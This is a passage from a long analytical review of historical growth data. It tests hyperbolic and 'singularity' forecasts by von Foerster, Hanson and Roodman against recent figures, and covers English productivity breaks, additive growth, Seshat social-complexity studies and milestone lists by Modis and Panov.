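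| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion |

The forecast held up well for more than thirty years. Willms notes that in 1994, halfway between publication and the predicted doomsday, population was still slightly ahead of the curve. Population fell behind within the next year or two, and by 2000 the formula overestimated it by about 11%.

The growth rate had diverged from the formula much earlier. In 1968, when world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year, the formula gave only 1.7%. The formula's rate kept rising while the actual rate fell along with birth rates, dropping below the formula's in the mid-1970s. Actual population stayed above the formula's figure for almost twenty more years because of the lead it had built up. Judged by total population alone, the model would have seemed to work two decades after its central rule, that the growth rate rises with population, had stopped holding.

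The doomsday prediction has already failed. In early October 2026, about five weeks before the predicted date of 13 November, the formula gives some 1.7 trillion people, about 200 times the actual population, and requires the population to double within weeks.

Willms added the data since 1960 and found that the figures no longer support the equation. He proposed replacement equations in which growth slows as population approaches a limit. These have five free parameters, while he counts two in von Foerster's original. The extra parameters let them fit the slowdown, but Willms proposed them after it had happened, so they have yet to pass a test against new data.

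### World output since 2000

Hanson's May 2000 paper put the doubling time of the industrial era at 6.3 years. At that rate, output would have grown almost sixteenfold between 2000 and 2025. It actually grew about 2.4-fold, or 3.5% a year, based on Roodman's series to 2019 and International Monetary Fund estimates after that.

That comparison is unfair to Hanson, because growth in his preferred CES model is still rising towards that rate. The model implies growth of 5.5% a year for 2000 to 2025. His simple sum of exponentials, which has a 15-year doubling time, implies 4.6%. Hanson's data also include De Long's adjustment for new goods, so the comparable figure for recent growth might be about 4.2%.

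| Forecast | Period | Forecast growth per year | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, CES model | 2000–2025 | 5.5% | 3.5% (about 4.2% with De Long's adjustment) |
| Hanson, simple sum | 2000–2025 | 4.6% | 3.5% (about 4.2% with De Long's adjustment) |
| Roodman, preferred fit | 2019–2025 | 7.6% | 2.9% |

The simple sum did reasonably well. The CES model, on which Hanson based his forecast of a doubling time of weeks, did worse. It predicted that growth would keep rising through the early twenty-first century, but it didn't. The model's 6.3-year doubling time is therefore a poor starting point for estimating the speed of any later era. These results don't test whether another era will come, because most of the dates Hanson gave for that are decades away.

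Roodman's forecast has been tested over a shorter period. On his preferred curve, which reaches infinity in 2047, GWP grows by 55% between 2019 and 2025. The actual increase was about 19%. The pandemic explains only part of the gap. Output fell by about 3% in 2020 and rose by more than 6% in 2021. Since then it has grown by between 3% and 4% a year, compared with 7% to 8% on the curve.

The model exaggerates random swings, which makes this result look ordinary, as it did the shortfall of the 2010s. Over six years the swings add up to about 25%, only slightly less than the gap. A model that assumes too much noise is hard to refute, so a test has to check the assumed noise as well as the curve.

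The slowdown since 1965 is stronger evidence against the smooth curve than these six years are. A commenter on the post *Hyperbolic growth* points out that the world economy has doubled three times since 1965, while its growth rate has fallen from around 6% to 3.5%. If B were 0.55, three doublings should have tripled the growth rate, to about 19%. Growth was unusually high in 1965, but starting from 5% would still give a prediction of nearly 16%. Christiano's test for acceleration was to look a few doublings ahead and see whether growth had risen. By that test, the past sixty years are clear evidence against his view. He acknowledged in the exchange that the modern slowdown was one of the main pieces of evidence against continuous acceleration, but pointed out that Hanson's fitted model did not predict it either.

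The idea that growth stays roughly constant within an era is simpler than either fitted model and has done best. A forecaster who in 2000 had projected the previous few decades forward at just under 4% a year would have been more accurate than both Hanson and Roodman. This supports Hanson's account of growth within an era, but not his claims about when eras end or how fast the next one will be.

### What the world totals can settle

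Estimates of world output are accurate enough to rule out a single growth rate since the start of farming. Growth of 3% a year since 1500 would have multiplied output more than two million times, but the actual increase was about 300-fold. No plausible error in the estimates could explain the difference. Modern figures also show that growth has not risen with the size of the economy since the 1960s. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind the long-term trend.

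The smooth and stepped accounts disagree about how growth rose from below 0.1% a year to several per cent. Estimates of the population in 1 CE are too uncertain to show whether the rise began in antiquity or around 1500. Even with perfect totals, an abrupt change in one country or industry might not show up, just as regional jumps to farming don't. The economic historian Anton Howes, who also commented on Garfinkel's essay, gave the example of an astonishing improvement in manufacturing in 1300, which might have had a negligible effect on total output because farming made up so much of the economy.

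## National records: the Industrial Revolution and the two centuries after it

World totals can hide an abrupt change in a single country, so the Industrial Revolution is easier to study in the records of England, where it began. Usable figures for English wages and population go back to the thirteenth century, and economists have used them to estimate when growth started and whether it started suddenly.

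### Testing for a break

The simplest test for a structural break needs a date chosen in advance, such as 1800. A researcher fits the series once with a single average growth rate and once with separate averages before and after 1800. Two averages always fit at least as well as one, so the test is whether the improvement is large compared with the scatter of the data. In a long series with no break, the usual test statistic exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time.

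The 3.84 threshold is too low if the researcher chose the date after looking at the data. Trying every date and keeping the best one gives many chances to find a fluke. If growth never changed, the best date will still pass the threshold about a third of the time, even when the search leaves out the first and last 15% of the series.

Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, lists tests for breaks of unknown timing among the field's three main innovations of the previous fifteen years. These tests find the date with the strongest evidence of a break and compare that evidence with the strongest that the same search would find in series without a break. This raises the 5% threshold to about 8.6. In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to several breaks. Their method finds the dates that minimise the squared errors for one break, two breaks and so on,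 and accepts another break only if it improves the fit by more than a search would normally produce by chance.

### English productivity from wages and population

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour, capital and land, for England from 1250 to 1870. They infer it from wages and population, which are among the best-measured series for the period. When land is fixed, each extra worker adds less output than the last, so wages fall as population rises. In its simplest form, their equation is

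w = φ + a − α × l

where w, a and l are the logarithms of the real wage, productivity and the number of workers, and φ is a constant. The slope α measures how strongly population growth depresses wages. Once α is known, any rise in wages that population cannot explain counts as productivity growth.

To estimate α, Bouscasse and colleagues use the Black Death, which cut the workforce for reasons unrelated to productivity. They compare the 1340s with the 1360s and skip the 1350s because a 1351 law capped wages. This gives an α of 0.70, so halving the workforce would raise wages by about 62% if productivity stayed the same.

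Plagues halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If productivity had grown in the meantime, wages would have been higher at the same population. Later in the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together.

The model allows productivity growth to change twice. Bouscasse and colleagues fixed one change at 1810, to represent the Industrial Revolution, and estimated the date of the other from the data, with 1600 the most likely. They conclude that growth began before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which some economists credit with making property secure enough for growth. In the simple model, however, the probability that the change came before 1680 is only 73%. The evidence for 1600 is stronger in the fuller models. The 1810 date is an assumption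 in all of them, so their results don't show whether it is right.

The estimated size of the later change depends heavily on how the model treats land.

| Model | Growth per decade before 1600 | 1600 to about 1800 | From 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| With capital, land's importance constant | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| With capital, land's importance falling after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

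Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the last model. Before steam power, most energy came from people, animals and firewood, all of which needed land. By 1850, coal supplied about 92% of the energy used in England and Wales, and total energy use had risen about elevenfold since 1700. The model therefore attributes much of the growth after 1760 to the easing of the land shortage, leaving less to be explained by productivity.

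The 95% ranges for the two periods of growth in this model, 1–4% and 3–8% a decade, overlap slightly. The Industrial Revolution looks fairly modest here only because the model treats part of it, the removal of a limit that had held back the whole economy, as separate from productivity growth. For someone forecasting output, removing that limit is just as important as a rise in measured productivity.

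The estimated start of productivity growth has stayed at 1600 through several revisions, while the estimated rate has fallen. Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021) reproduces an early abstract that gives growth of 4% a decade between 1600 and 1810. A draft by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2023) gives 3% for 1600–1760, and the 2025 published version gives 2% from 1600. The economic historian Gregory Clark had earlier estimated that productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. His estimate differs from the later ones partly because of an error in his 2010 series, which created a false drop of about a fifth between 1540 and 1550.

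These results do not rule out very slow growth before 1600. Kremer's population figures for 1200–1500 imply productivity growth of about 0.4% a decade, which is within the margin of error for England. The English data are therefore compatible with a long, slight acceleration before the seventeenth century, but provide no evidence for one.

### Output per person and the Black Death

Broadberry and colleagues (2015) estimated output directly in *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870*, by adding up farming, industry and services. They found that output per person doubled between 1270 and 1700, which they describe as a persistent upward trend. Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, extended the series to 1913 and fitted straight trend lines to its logarithm, with breaks between them.

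| Period | Trend growth of output per person per year | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1270–1663, excluding 1348–1352 | 0.03% | 0.00–0.06% |
| 1663–1707 | 0.84% | 0.68–1.00% |
| 1707–1822 | 0.27% | 0.21–0.33% |
| 1822–1913 | 1.03% | 0.97–1.09% |

The Black Death appears here as a level shock, which did not change the trend of output per person or total output for long. Output per person rose by 36% between 1348 and 1352, because far fewer people shared the same land, and then grew at the same slow rate as before. Since the population fell by nearly half, total output must have fallen by about a third.

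Almost all of the doubling in output per person before 1700 came from the plague and a spurt in the 44 years after 1663. The plague multiplied output per person by 1.36 and the spurt multiplied it by about 1.45, for a combined factor of 1.97. Growth averaged 0.2% a year over these centuries but was never steady at that rate.

By 1630, once the population had recovered, the day wage was back at its level of 1300, but the trend in output per person kept the gain from the plague. Longer working years do not explain the difference, because days worked had also returned to their old level by the early seventeenth century, according to estimates that Bouscasse and colleagues cite. Their model suggests that the wage gains lasted so long because population responded only weakly to income, taking between about 115 and 355 years to make up half of a loss.

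Crafts and Mills chose the break dates by eye, starting from the account in Broadberry and colleagues, because the automatic methods were not designed for joined trend lines and usually assume that errors in neighbouring years are unrelated. But they calculated their narrow ranges as if the dates were known. When they used a smoothing method that lets trend growth drift, the standard errors were about 0.8 percentage points and no two periods differed significantly. An earlier study by Greasley and colleagues imposed two breaks on the same output series, extended to 2011, and placed them in 1582 and 1853.

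The English evidence supports two increases in growth better than one sudden break. Growth became clearly positive in the seventeenth century and rose again in the nineteenth, though the size of the second increase depends on the measure. The pattern is simplest in industrial output per person, which had trend growth of 0.15% a year before 1663, 0.63% from then until 1822 and 1.62% afterwards. A slow build-up fits total output per person less well, because its growth fell by about two-thirds after 1707 and stayed low for over a century while the economy kept expanding.

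England was also unusual. *Seven Centuries of European Economic Growth and Decline* (Fouquet and Broadberry, 2015) provides annual figures for six European countries. A break in the English record shows when growth began at the economic frontier. Other countries reached that frontier much later or not at all.

### Growth by constant amounts

All these studies measure growth in percentages, which is natural if each improvement in technology multiplies what came before. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, argues that productivity instead rises by roughly constant amounts. If A is TFP, the exponential model and the additive model are, respectively,

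A(t + τ) = A(t) × e^(g × τ)

A(t + τ) = A(t) + b × τ

Here τ is the number of years ahead, g is a constant growth rate and b is a constant yearly step. In the United States, TFP has risen by about 0.025 a year since 1947, with its 1947 level set to 1. That step was growth of 2.5% at first, 1.25% after 40 years, when TFP had doubled, and 1% after 60 years. In the superexponential equation, with TFP as the measure of size, this corresponds to a B of −1.

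The models are hard to tell apart over short periods. From a starting level of 1 and an initial growth rate of 2%, the exponential model gives 1.22 after ten years and the additive model gives 1.20. After 40 years they give 2.23 and 1.80. This may help explain why economists adopted the exponential model in the 1950s. Robert Solow's original data covered only 1909 to 1949, with a change of pace in the middle, and do not favour either model.

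Philippon's main test uses each model to forecast TFP ten years ahead from the data available at the time. For the United States after 1947, the typical error was 4.7% of average TFP for the additive model and 6.4% for the exponential one. To check whether the gap could be luck, he simulated 5,000 histories in which growth really was exponential. The additive model had the smaller error by that much in under 2% of them, and in about 4% of those in which growth happened to slow down.

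In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) test the models on American data from 1890 to 2022. They let the yearly step or the growth rate drift over time and score each model by the probability it gave to the level of TFP ten years later. They begin with a 90% probability that the exponential model is right. The evidence is inconclusive until about the 1970s, but by the end of the series the additive model has nearly all the weight. It also does better when both models allow for breaks.

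In data for 23 countries since 1950, the additive model has the smaller ten-year error in 22, and its error is 44% smaller in the median country. The text names Ireland as the exception, but the table of errors shows that it was Greece. Productivity in South Korea and Taiwan also rose almost linearly during their "miracle" decades. The results for China are ambiguous, because growth jumped around 1980 and sped up further between 2000 and 2010.

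These tests are convincing evidence against constant exponential growth in TFP since the Second World War, but weaker evidence that the steps are exactly constant. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reject models in which the steps grow slowly. The results from the 23 countries are also far from independent, since many of the countries shared a post-war boom and a later slowdown. In addition, ten-year forecasts made in neighbouring years overlap.

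Over longer periods, additive growth fits the data only if the steps sometimes become larger. Philippon's earlier paper dates these increases to about 1650, 1830 and 1930. The growth rates below follow from his step sizes and TFP levels.

| Period | Yearly step (TFP in 1930 = 1) | Growth at the start | Growth at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650–1830 | 0.00105 | 0.35% | 0.2% |
| 1830–1930 | 0.0046 | 0.9% | 0.5% |
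| 1930–2020 | 0.0418 | 4.2% | 0.9% |

On this account, history accelerates only at the breaks, and percentage growth slows between them. The step more than quadrupled in 1830 and rose ninefold in 1930, when American industry was applying electricity and the internal combustion engine on a large scale.

The ninefold rise comes partly from how Philippon built the series. He uses a rough estimate of British TFP, derived from output per person, until 1930 and measured US TFP from then on. In the American data alone, Jones and colleagues find that the yearly step rose only about three-and-a-half-fold between the early twentieth century and 1950. Philippon's Bai–Perron test strongly supports a break in the American data in 1933, with a statistic of 21.7, far above even the stricter threshold used when the break date is found by searching. He reports no such test for 1650 or 1830.

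The additive model also cannot predict breaks. Both models badly underestimated American productivity in the 1950s because neither could predict the change in the 1930s. A forecaster who extends the current straight line therefore assumes that the next break will not come soon, and the model provides no way to check this assumption.

### Steady growth at the frontier

The main evidence against continuing acceleration is that, in Maddison's estimates, growth in US output per person showed no lasting upward trend between 1820 and 2008. Output per person rose about 25-fold over that period, an average of 1.7% a year.

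| Period | US output per person, growth per year | US total output, growth per year | World total output, growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1870 | 1.3% | 4.2% | 0.9% |
| 1870–1913 | 1.8% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.6% | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| 1950–1973 | 2.5% | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| 1973–2008 | 1.8% | 2.9% | 3.4% |

World output grew more than 70-fold over these 188 years. If growth at the frontier had risen in proportion to world output raised to the power 0.55, Roodman's value for B, it would have become about ten times faster. This comparison is rough because Roodman's equation describes total world output, but the effect of a growing stock of ideas should be easiest to see in output per person in the leading economy.

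World growth accelerated until about 1970. Much of the acceleration came from faster population growth and from industry spreading to countries that had been growing slowly. Countries that are catching up can grow faster than the leader by adopting existing technology. This can accelerate world growth even if the leader's own growth does not speed up, but the acceleration ends when most countries have industrialised. The world growth record for the nineteenth and twentieth centuries is therefore weaker evidence for a general law of acceleration than it seems.

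The steady American average is also compatible with additive growth, even though additive growth implies a falling percentage rate. If the rate falls between breaks and jumps at each one, its average can stay about the same for two centuries. Investment also slows the fall in the growth rate of output per hour, because firms add machinery as productivity rises. Why growth per person stayed so close to 2% for so long is a question for growth theory.

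Growth in the leading economies has slowed since the early 1970s. In Maddison's figures, growth of output per person fell from about 4% a year in 1950–1973 to under 2% afterwards in Western Europe, and from about 8% to about 2% in Japan. Some slowdown was inevitable once these countries had rebuilt after the war and caught up with much of American technology, but the actual slowdown was larger. *Drift and Breaks in Labour Productivity* estimates that the underlying growth of output per hour in the euro area had fallen to 0.9% a year by the end of 2004. Philippon finds that the absolute yearly increase in TFP more than halved after 1990 in both the euro area and Japan, while it rose slightly in the United States. Productivity in the euro area and Japan has thus grown more slowly than even the additive model predicts.

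### One wave, or a singularity in the past

In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon interprets the American record as one exceptional wave. He argues that electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water and a few other inventions transformed daily life between 1870 and 1970, and that such changes, like first connecting a house to water and electricity, can happen only once. By his figures, American TFP grew by 1.89% a year from 1920 to 1970, and at about a third of that rate afterwards.

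Gordon's account explains why productivity growth peaked in the middle of the twentieth century, and it fits the break that Philippon finds around 1930. It is less convincing as a forecast. Every invention happens only once, so the forecast depends on the further claim that no equally important inventions remain. The slowdown since 1970 makes this claim more plausible but cannot establish it. An observer in 1900 could have used the slow productivity growth of the late nineteenth century to argue that the age of steam had been the exceptional wave.

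J. Bradford DeLong, the economist whose early income estimates Hanson used, and the statistician Cosma Shalizi place the great break earlier. DeLong (2013), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, reproduces a short 2010 text in which Shalizi says the singularity happened in the "long nineteenth century" and was over by the end of 1918. Shalizi's reasons include unpredictable technical progress, the disorientation it caused, and the growth of markets and bureaucracies that process information on a scale no person can follow. DeLong adds that before 1800 the economy changed so slowly that the change was visible only over about 500 years. From about 1750, economic change became the driving force of history within a single century.

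They use "singularity" to mean a rupture in human life, not the date at which a fitted curve reaches infinity. This is a persuasive description of the size of the change. The end date of 1918 fits the economic record poorly, because the largest rise in the American productivity step came around 1930 and world growth was fastest between 1950 and 1973. DeLong's longer timetable, with stages ending in 1870 and 2010, fits better. Neither version rules out another rupture. In a later introduction to his post, DeLong says only that people "may well never see" such a profound change happen so quickly again.

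Data up to 2026 have not changed this picture. World growth since 2022 has stayed well within its range since the 1970s. A recent rise in the growth rate at the frontier, including one caused by AI, would be hard to confirm so soon. Annual TFP growth in the United States has typically varied by about 1.2 percentage points around its average. If the underlying rate rose by a full percentage point, researchers would need about six years of data to detect the change if they fixed its date in advance, and about thirteen if they had to search for the date.

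## Social and political change in coded histories and welfare measures

Figures for output and productivity leave out much of what historians study, such as states, law, writing and religion. If these also changed in bursts, at the same times as the economy, the case for a few general transitions in human history would be stronger. Researchers have looked for such bursts by turning historical evidence into scores and comparing long-run measures of human welfare.

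### How Seshat scores past societies

Most of the statistical work on this question uses one database, Seshat: Global History Databank, which Peter Turchin of the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna and his colleagues launched in 2011. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of quantitative research on history, counts eight quantitative studies of social complexity, six of which use Seshat. Agreement among those six is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data.

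*Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2018) divided the world into ten regions and chose three areas in each: one where centralised societies appeared early, one late and one in between. *Rise of the war machines*, a Seshat study of military technology, describes an area as a fixed place about 100 kilometres across, such as a river basin or an island. For each century, the researchers identified the polity (any independent political unit, from a village to an empire) that controlled the area, and scored that polity as a whole. The records begin as early as 9600 BCE and stop in 1800 or 1900, just before local industrialisation.

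Each polity has 51 variables. Some are quantities, such as the population of the largest city, and many record whether something existed, such as professional judges or written history. Turchin and colleagues combined them into nine characteristics: population, territory, size of the largest city, levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, writing, kinds of text, and money.

Research assistants do the coding and specialists check it. If the evidence gives only a range, such as 1,000 to 2,000 people, the analysis draws values at random from around the middle of the range. If two experts disagree, the analysis uses each answer about half the time. About 3,700 of the 21,000 values were missing. The researchers predicted each missing value from the polity's known characteristics, added a random error, and repeated the whole procedure 20 times to see how much the gaps affected the results.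 Dropping incomplete records would have removed nearly half the data and left a single observation for Australia and Oceania.

### Plateaus and jumps in one measure of complexity

The nine characteristics rise and fall together. Turchin and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of variables that accounts for the most variation between cases. One combination accounted for 77% of the variation, and all nine characteristics contributed about equally to it.

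They also tested whether relationships found in nine regions could predict the characteristics of societies in the tenth. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the median accuracy was 0.91 for North America, 0.53 for Europe and 0.08 for Southeast Asia. The test needed complete records, so it is least informative about poorly documented societies.

Turchin and colleagues plotted the combined score over time and found that many areas had long periods of little change followed by large rises over a relatively short time. The score also fell often, sometimes dramatically.

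Part of this pattern comes from the method. A flat stretch means the researchers had no evidence of change, which is weaker than evidence that nothing changed. An area also takes the score of whichever polity controls it. If an empire conquers a valley of independent villages, the valley's score jumps to the empire's level at once, even if daily life there stays much the same. Turchin and colleagues note that a collapse can also be invisible when another large state takes over immediately. The jumps are good evidence of abrupt changes in political control, but weaker evidence that societies reorganised quickly.

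The score also has a practical ceiling, because a polity that already has courts, coins and written philosophy cannot gain them again. Seshat can therefore show bursts of change, but it has no equivalent of the growth rate of output and cannot show whether successive bursts were getting faster.

### Thresholds in size and information

Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, reanalysed the same data, which they count as 285 polities observed 414 times. They added the second most important combination of characteristics, which accounts for 6% of the variation. It is higher the more advanced a polity's writing, money and texts are for its size.

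As overall complexity rises, this second score falls, then rises, then falls again. Shin and colleagues conclude that polities at first mainly grow, then mainly improve how they handle information, then grow again. They call the turning points the Scale Threshold and the Information Threshold. The Kansai region of Japan was close to the Information Threshold in 400 CE and had crossed it by 500. By 600 it had a national treasury, a Chinese-style script and a law code. Of the six areas sampled in the Americas, only Cuzco, under the Inca, crossed the Information Threshold.

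These thresholds are levels of complexity, which societies reached at very different times. Upper Egypt was near the first threshold in about 3600 BCE, and Iceland in about 1000 CE. Each society could therefore develop unevenly without producing a worldwide burst. Shin and colleagues identified the pattern largely by eye, and they caution that the most complex polities may look alike only because Seshat's variables have reached their maximum values.

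Miranda and Freeman (2020), in *The two types of society*, sorted 271 Seshat societies into two broad types, with five smaller groups inside them. Two types would suggest that societies pass quickly through the stages in between. Shin and colleagues found two similar clusters, but think these are probably a statistical artefact, because Seshat's records begin at different dates and levels of complexity for different societies.

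### Farming, warfare and the size of states

In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) tested more than 100,000 combinations of 17 possible causes of social complexity, using data on 373 societies in 35 areas. They used conditions in one century to predict a society's size, hierarchy and government in the next. The best predictors were the productivity of farming, the time since farming began, and military technology, especially the spread of iron weapons and cavalry. Trade, irrigation, public works and religion added little predictive power.

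Their equation for size shows why plateaus and rapid rises might alternate:

S(next century) = −0.24 + 1.2 × S − 0.04 × S² + 0.10 × A + 0.00002 × L + 0.16 × C + random error

S combines population, territory and the size of the largest city on a scale of powers of ten, so a value of 6 corresponds to a polity of a million people. A is the farm yield in tonnes per hectare, L is the number of years since farming became common, and C rises from 0 to 2 as iron and cavalry arrive. The squared term slows growth as a polity gets larger, so S approaches a level set by the other terms and then fluctuates around it.

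With a yield of 1 tonne per hectare and 3,000 years of farming, the equation settles at about 36,000 people without iron or cavalry and about a million with both. Half of that rise, measured in S, takes less than three centuries. Once the polity has settled at the higher level, another thousand years of farming adds only about 18%. The published coefficients are rounded, so these sizes are only illustrative, but cavalry is clearly an upward level shock in this model.

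The scale of the largest states in the record followed a similar pattern. It rose during the third millennium BCE, stagnated in the second, rose quickly in the first and then fluctuated around the same level for about 1,500 years. Turchin and colleagues link the rises to changes in warfare.

| Military change | Largest territories that followed |
|---|---|
| Bronze weapons | over 100,000 square kilometres |
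| Chariots | over 1 million |
| Iron and cavalry | over 3 million |
| Gunpowder | larger again, with the European colonial empires |

This explanation is plausible because very large empires appeared three or four centuries after cavalry in each major part of Eurasia. But mounted warfare began only once, on the steppes north of the Black and Caspian Seas, and spread from there, so the Eurasian cases are not fully independent. In a partly separate case, the Comanche came to control the southern Great Plains in the eighteenth century, after the Spanish brought horses to the Americas.

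Farming had a much slower political effect. The most common gap between the spread of farming in a region and its first large state was about two thousand years. In 23% of the regions where farming was common by 500 BCE, no large state formed before 1500 CE.

Turchin's book *The Great Holocene Transformation* (2025) treats the shift from foraging bands to states as one "Major Evolutionary Transition", comparable to the appearance of multicellular life. According to a notice in Eurasia Review, the book uses data on more than 800 societies and again finds that warfare was the main driver. The number of transitions therefore depends on the timescale, since the same ten thousand years can be counted as one transition or as four military revolutions.

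### How missing evidence can reverse a result

In 2019 Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues used the Seshat database to argue in *Nature* that belief in moralising gods appeared only after societies had reached about a million people. Such gods care how people treat each other and punish wrongdoing. *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues, 2021) found that 61% of the data points on these beliefs were missing, mostly for smaller populations. The original analysis had treated the missing values as evidence that the beliefs were absent.

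An imaginary kingdom reaches a million people in the year 800, and its oldest surviving texts, from 900, describe a god who punishes theft. No evidence of its earlier beliefs survives. If researchers code the god as absent before 900, belief in it seems to begin a century after the kingdom became large. If they leave the earlier centuries blank, they cannot tell whether the belief or the large population came first. If they fill the gap using better-documented small societies, and most of those had such gods, they would infer that the belief probably came first.

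The real result was just as sensitive to the treatment of missing data. In an earlier version of their critique, *Treatment of missing data determines conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, Beheim and colleagues reported that moralising gods came before increases in complexity when they used only the recorded values or standard ways of filling the gaps. Whitehouse and colleagues retracted their original paper. A corrected and extended version, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, reports that fixing the errors did not significantly change the main findings. But it also uses an expanded database and new measures of belief, so its agreement with the retracted paper does not show that the original treatment of missing data was harmless.

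The same problem could create false bursts in other histories. Writing preserves evidence of laws, officials and beliefs, so many features become visible when a society starts to keep records. Counting unknown features as absent would then make complexity appear to jump. The 2018 study is less vulnerable because only about 18% of its values were missing and it estimated them statistically. But small early societies were the hardest to code, so the plateau before a jump is less certain than the level after it.

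### Six measures of human welfare

Seshat's records stop before industrialisation, so they cannot be used to compare earlier social changes with those of the past two centuries. Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* (2017) makes that comparison using six measures of welfare and empowerment, covering 1000 BCE to 2000 CE.

| Measure | Basis for the period before 1800 | Coverage |
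|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | a slowly rising line between 25 and 30 years | world |
| Income per person | De Long's estimates | world |
| Share of people in extreme poverty | a gradual line; estimates begin in 1820 | world |
| Energy capture per person | Ian Morris's estimates | leading regions of East and West |
| War-making capacity | Ian Morris's scores | leading regions of East and West |
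| Share of people living in democracies | zero; ratings begin in 1800 | world |

Almost all the visible change comes after 1800. Life expectancy may have varied by about five years before industrialisation, but its highest level by 2000 was about 36 years above the pre-industrial peak. Income per person stayed between roughly $90 and $200 until 1800 and reached $6,539 in 2000. Muehlhauser concludes that no other transition in recorded history compares with this one, but he leaves out the agricultural revolution because it predates written records and the data are so limited.

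For three of the six measures, however, the flat line before 1800 is largely an assumption. The assumption is reasonable, since nobody thinks that most people in the ancient world lived to 65 or voted, but it means the line cannot be used to tell whether earlier changes came in bursts.

The two measures from the historian Ian Morris contain more information but have serious limits. Energy capture covers food, fuel and raw materials, in kilocalories per person per day. Morris estimated it from many kinds of historical evidence for the most developed part of the East and of the West, and these "cores" moved over time. Muehlhauser expects a world average to rise less steeply. War-making capacity, which Muehlhauser uses to represent technology in general, has no natural unit. Morris scored it by judging one army's strength against that of another that might have existed a thousand years later.

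The income figures exaggerate the contrast because they include De Long's fourfold adjustment for goods invented since 1800. Income rises about 33-fold between 1800 and 2000 with the adjustment and about eightfold without it. Muehlhauser found no usable long-run data on happiness, social ties or slavery, so the six measures may agree with each other more than a fuller set would.

All his main charts use a linear scale, which hides earlier proportional changes, as it does for GWP. When income doubles from $90 to $180, the line rises by just over 1% of the chart's height. This is how cavalry can be the strongest predictor in Seshat and almost invisible in Morris's scores. Cavalry may have helped make states many times larger, but it added very little military power compared with aircraft and nuclear weapons.

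A logarithmic scale would make these earlier changes visible, but the bend around 1800 would remain. Pre-industrial incomes ranged from $90 to $200, little more than one doubling, over nearly 3,000 years. Income then doubled five times in the next 200 years, or about three times without De Long's adjustment.

### Where social and economic timing differ

Political change before industrialisation did not closely follow economic growth. The largest states stopped growing for about 1,500 years after the rise of the cavalry empires, while the usual estimates show world population roughly doubling. Conquest can also make a state ten times larger without increasing world output.

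The regional collapses in Seshat also hardly show up in world totals. Muehlhauser lists 13 of the deadliest catastrophes in recorded history, which killed between about 0.8% and 9.7% of the world's people, and finds that none had a lasting effect on world population.

The measures agree much better after 1800, though they did not all change at the same time. In De Long's figures, income per person more than tripled between 1800 and 1900. Muehlhauser cites Max Roser's estimates that world life expectancy has more than doubled since 1900, to almost 70. That implies it was below 35 in 1900, so most of the improvement came a century or more after the Industrial Revolution began. Muehlhauser assumes for convenience that industrialisation was the main cause of all these changes, but he thinks this is "quite plausibly wrong".

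Industrialisation is therefore the only period in these records when a lasting rise in economic growth clearly coincided with a broad change in how people lived. Earlier, states expanded in bursts, but their size mostly levelled off afterwards. A forecaster who counted each burst as a precedent for faster economic growth would overestimate how often such transitions happen.

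## Lists of turning points and jumps in single technologies

Anyone who counts bursts of change has to decide what qualifies as one. Several writers have listed the most important events since the origin of the galaxy or of life and measured how the gaps between them shrink. Their lists seem to show an acceleration that began billions of years before there was an economy. Other researchers have looked for jumps in one technology at a time, using measures such as the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Their data are better, but each series covers only a small part of history.

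### How a list becomes a date

The forecaster Theodore Modis built the best-known list. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he combined thirteen sets of major events into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. He assumed that all of them were equally important and defined importance as the complexity a milestone adds, multiplied by the time until the next one. It follows that

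complexity added = constant / years until the next milestone

Measured complexity doubles when the gap between events halves, so it depends only on the events' dates, not on what they changed.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil reproduced these milestones, without the Big Bang, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He plotted the years until the next event against the years before the present on logarithmic axes, and the points fell close to a straight line. Kurzweil is famous for predicting a "singularity", a profound transformation of society by machine intelligence, around 2045. That date, which does not come from the milestones, rests largely on trends in computer hardware, according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015).

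The Russian physicist Alexander Panov separately compiled a list of 20 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc. He plotted one divided by each gap, which gives the number of events per year. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, did the same for both lists and fitted the equation

events per year = C / (T − year)

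where T is the date at which the rate becomes infinite. For the list that Kurzweil took from Modis, C is 2.054 and T is 2029. For Panov's list, C is 1.886 and T is 2027. The first equation implies about one major event per thousand years in 29 CE and one per century in 1829. In both cases it accounts for about 99.9% of the variation in the rate.

Korotayev also reports earlier attempts to calculate such a date.

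| Calculation | Published | Date of infinite rate |
|---|---|---|
| Henry Adams | 1909 | 1921 or 2025 |
| Sergey Grinchenko | 2001 | 1981 |
| Panov, from his own list | 2005 | 2004 |
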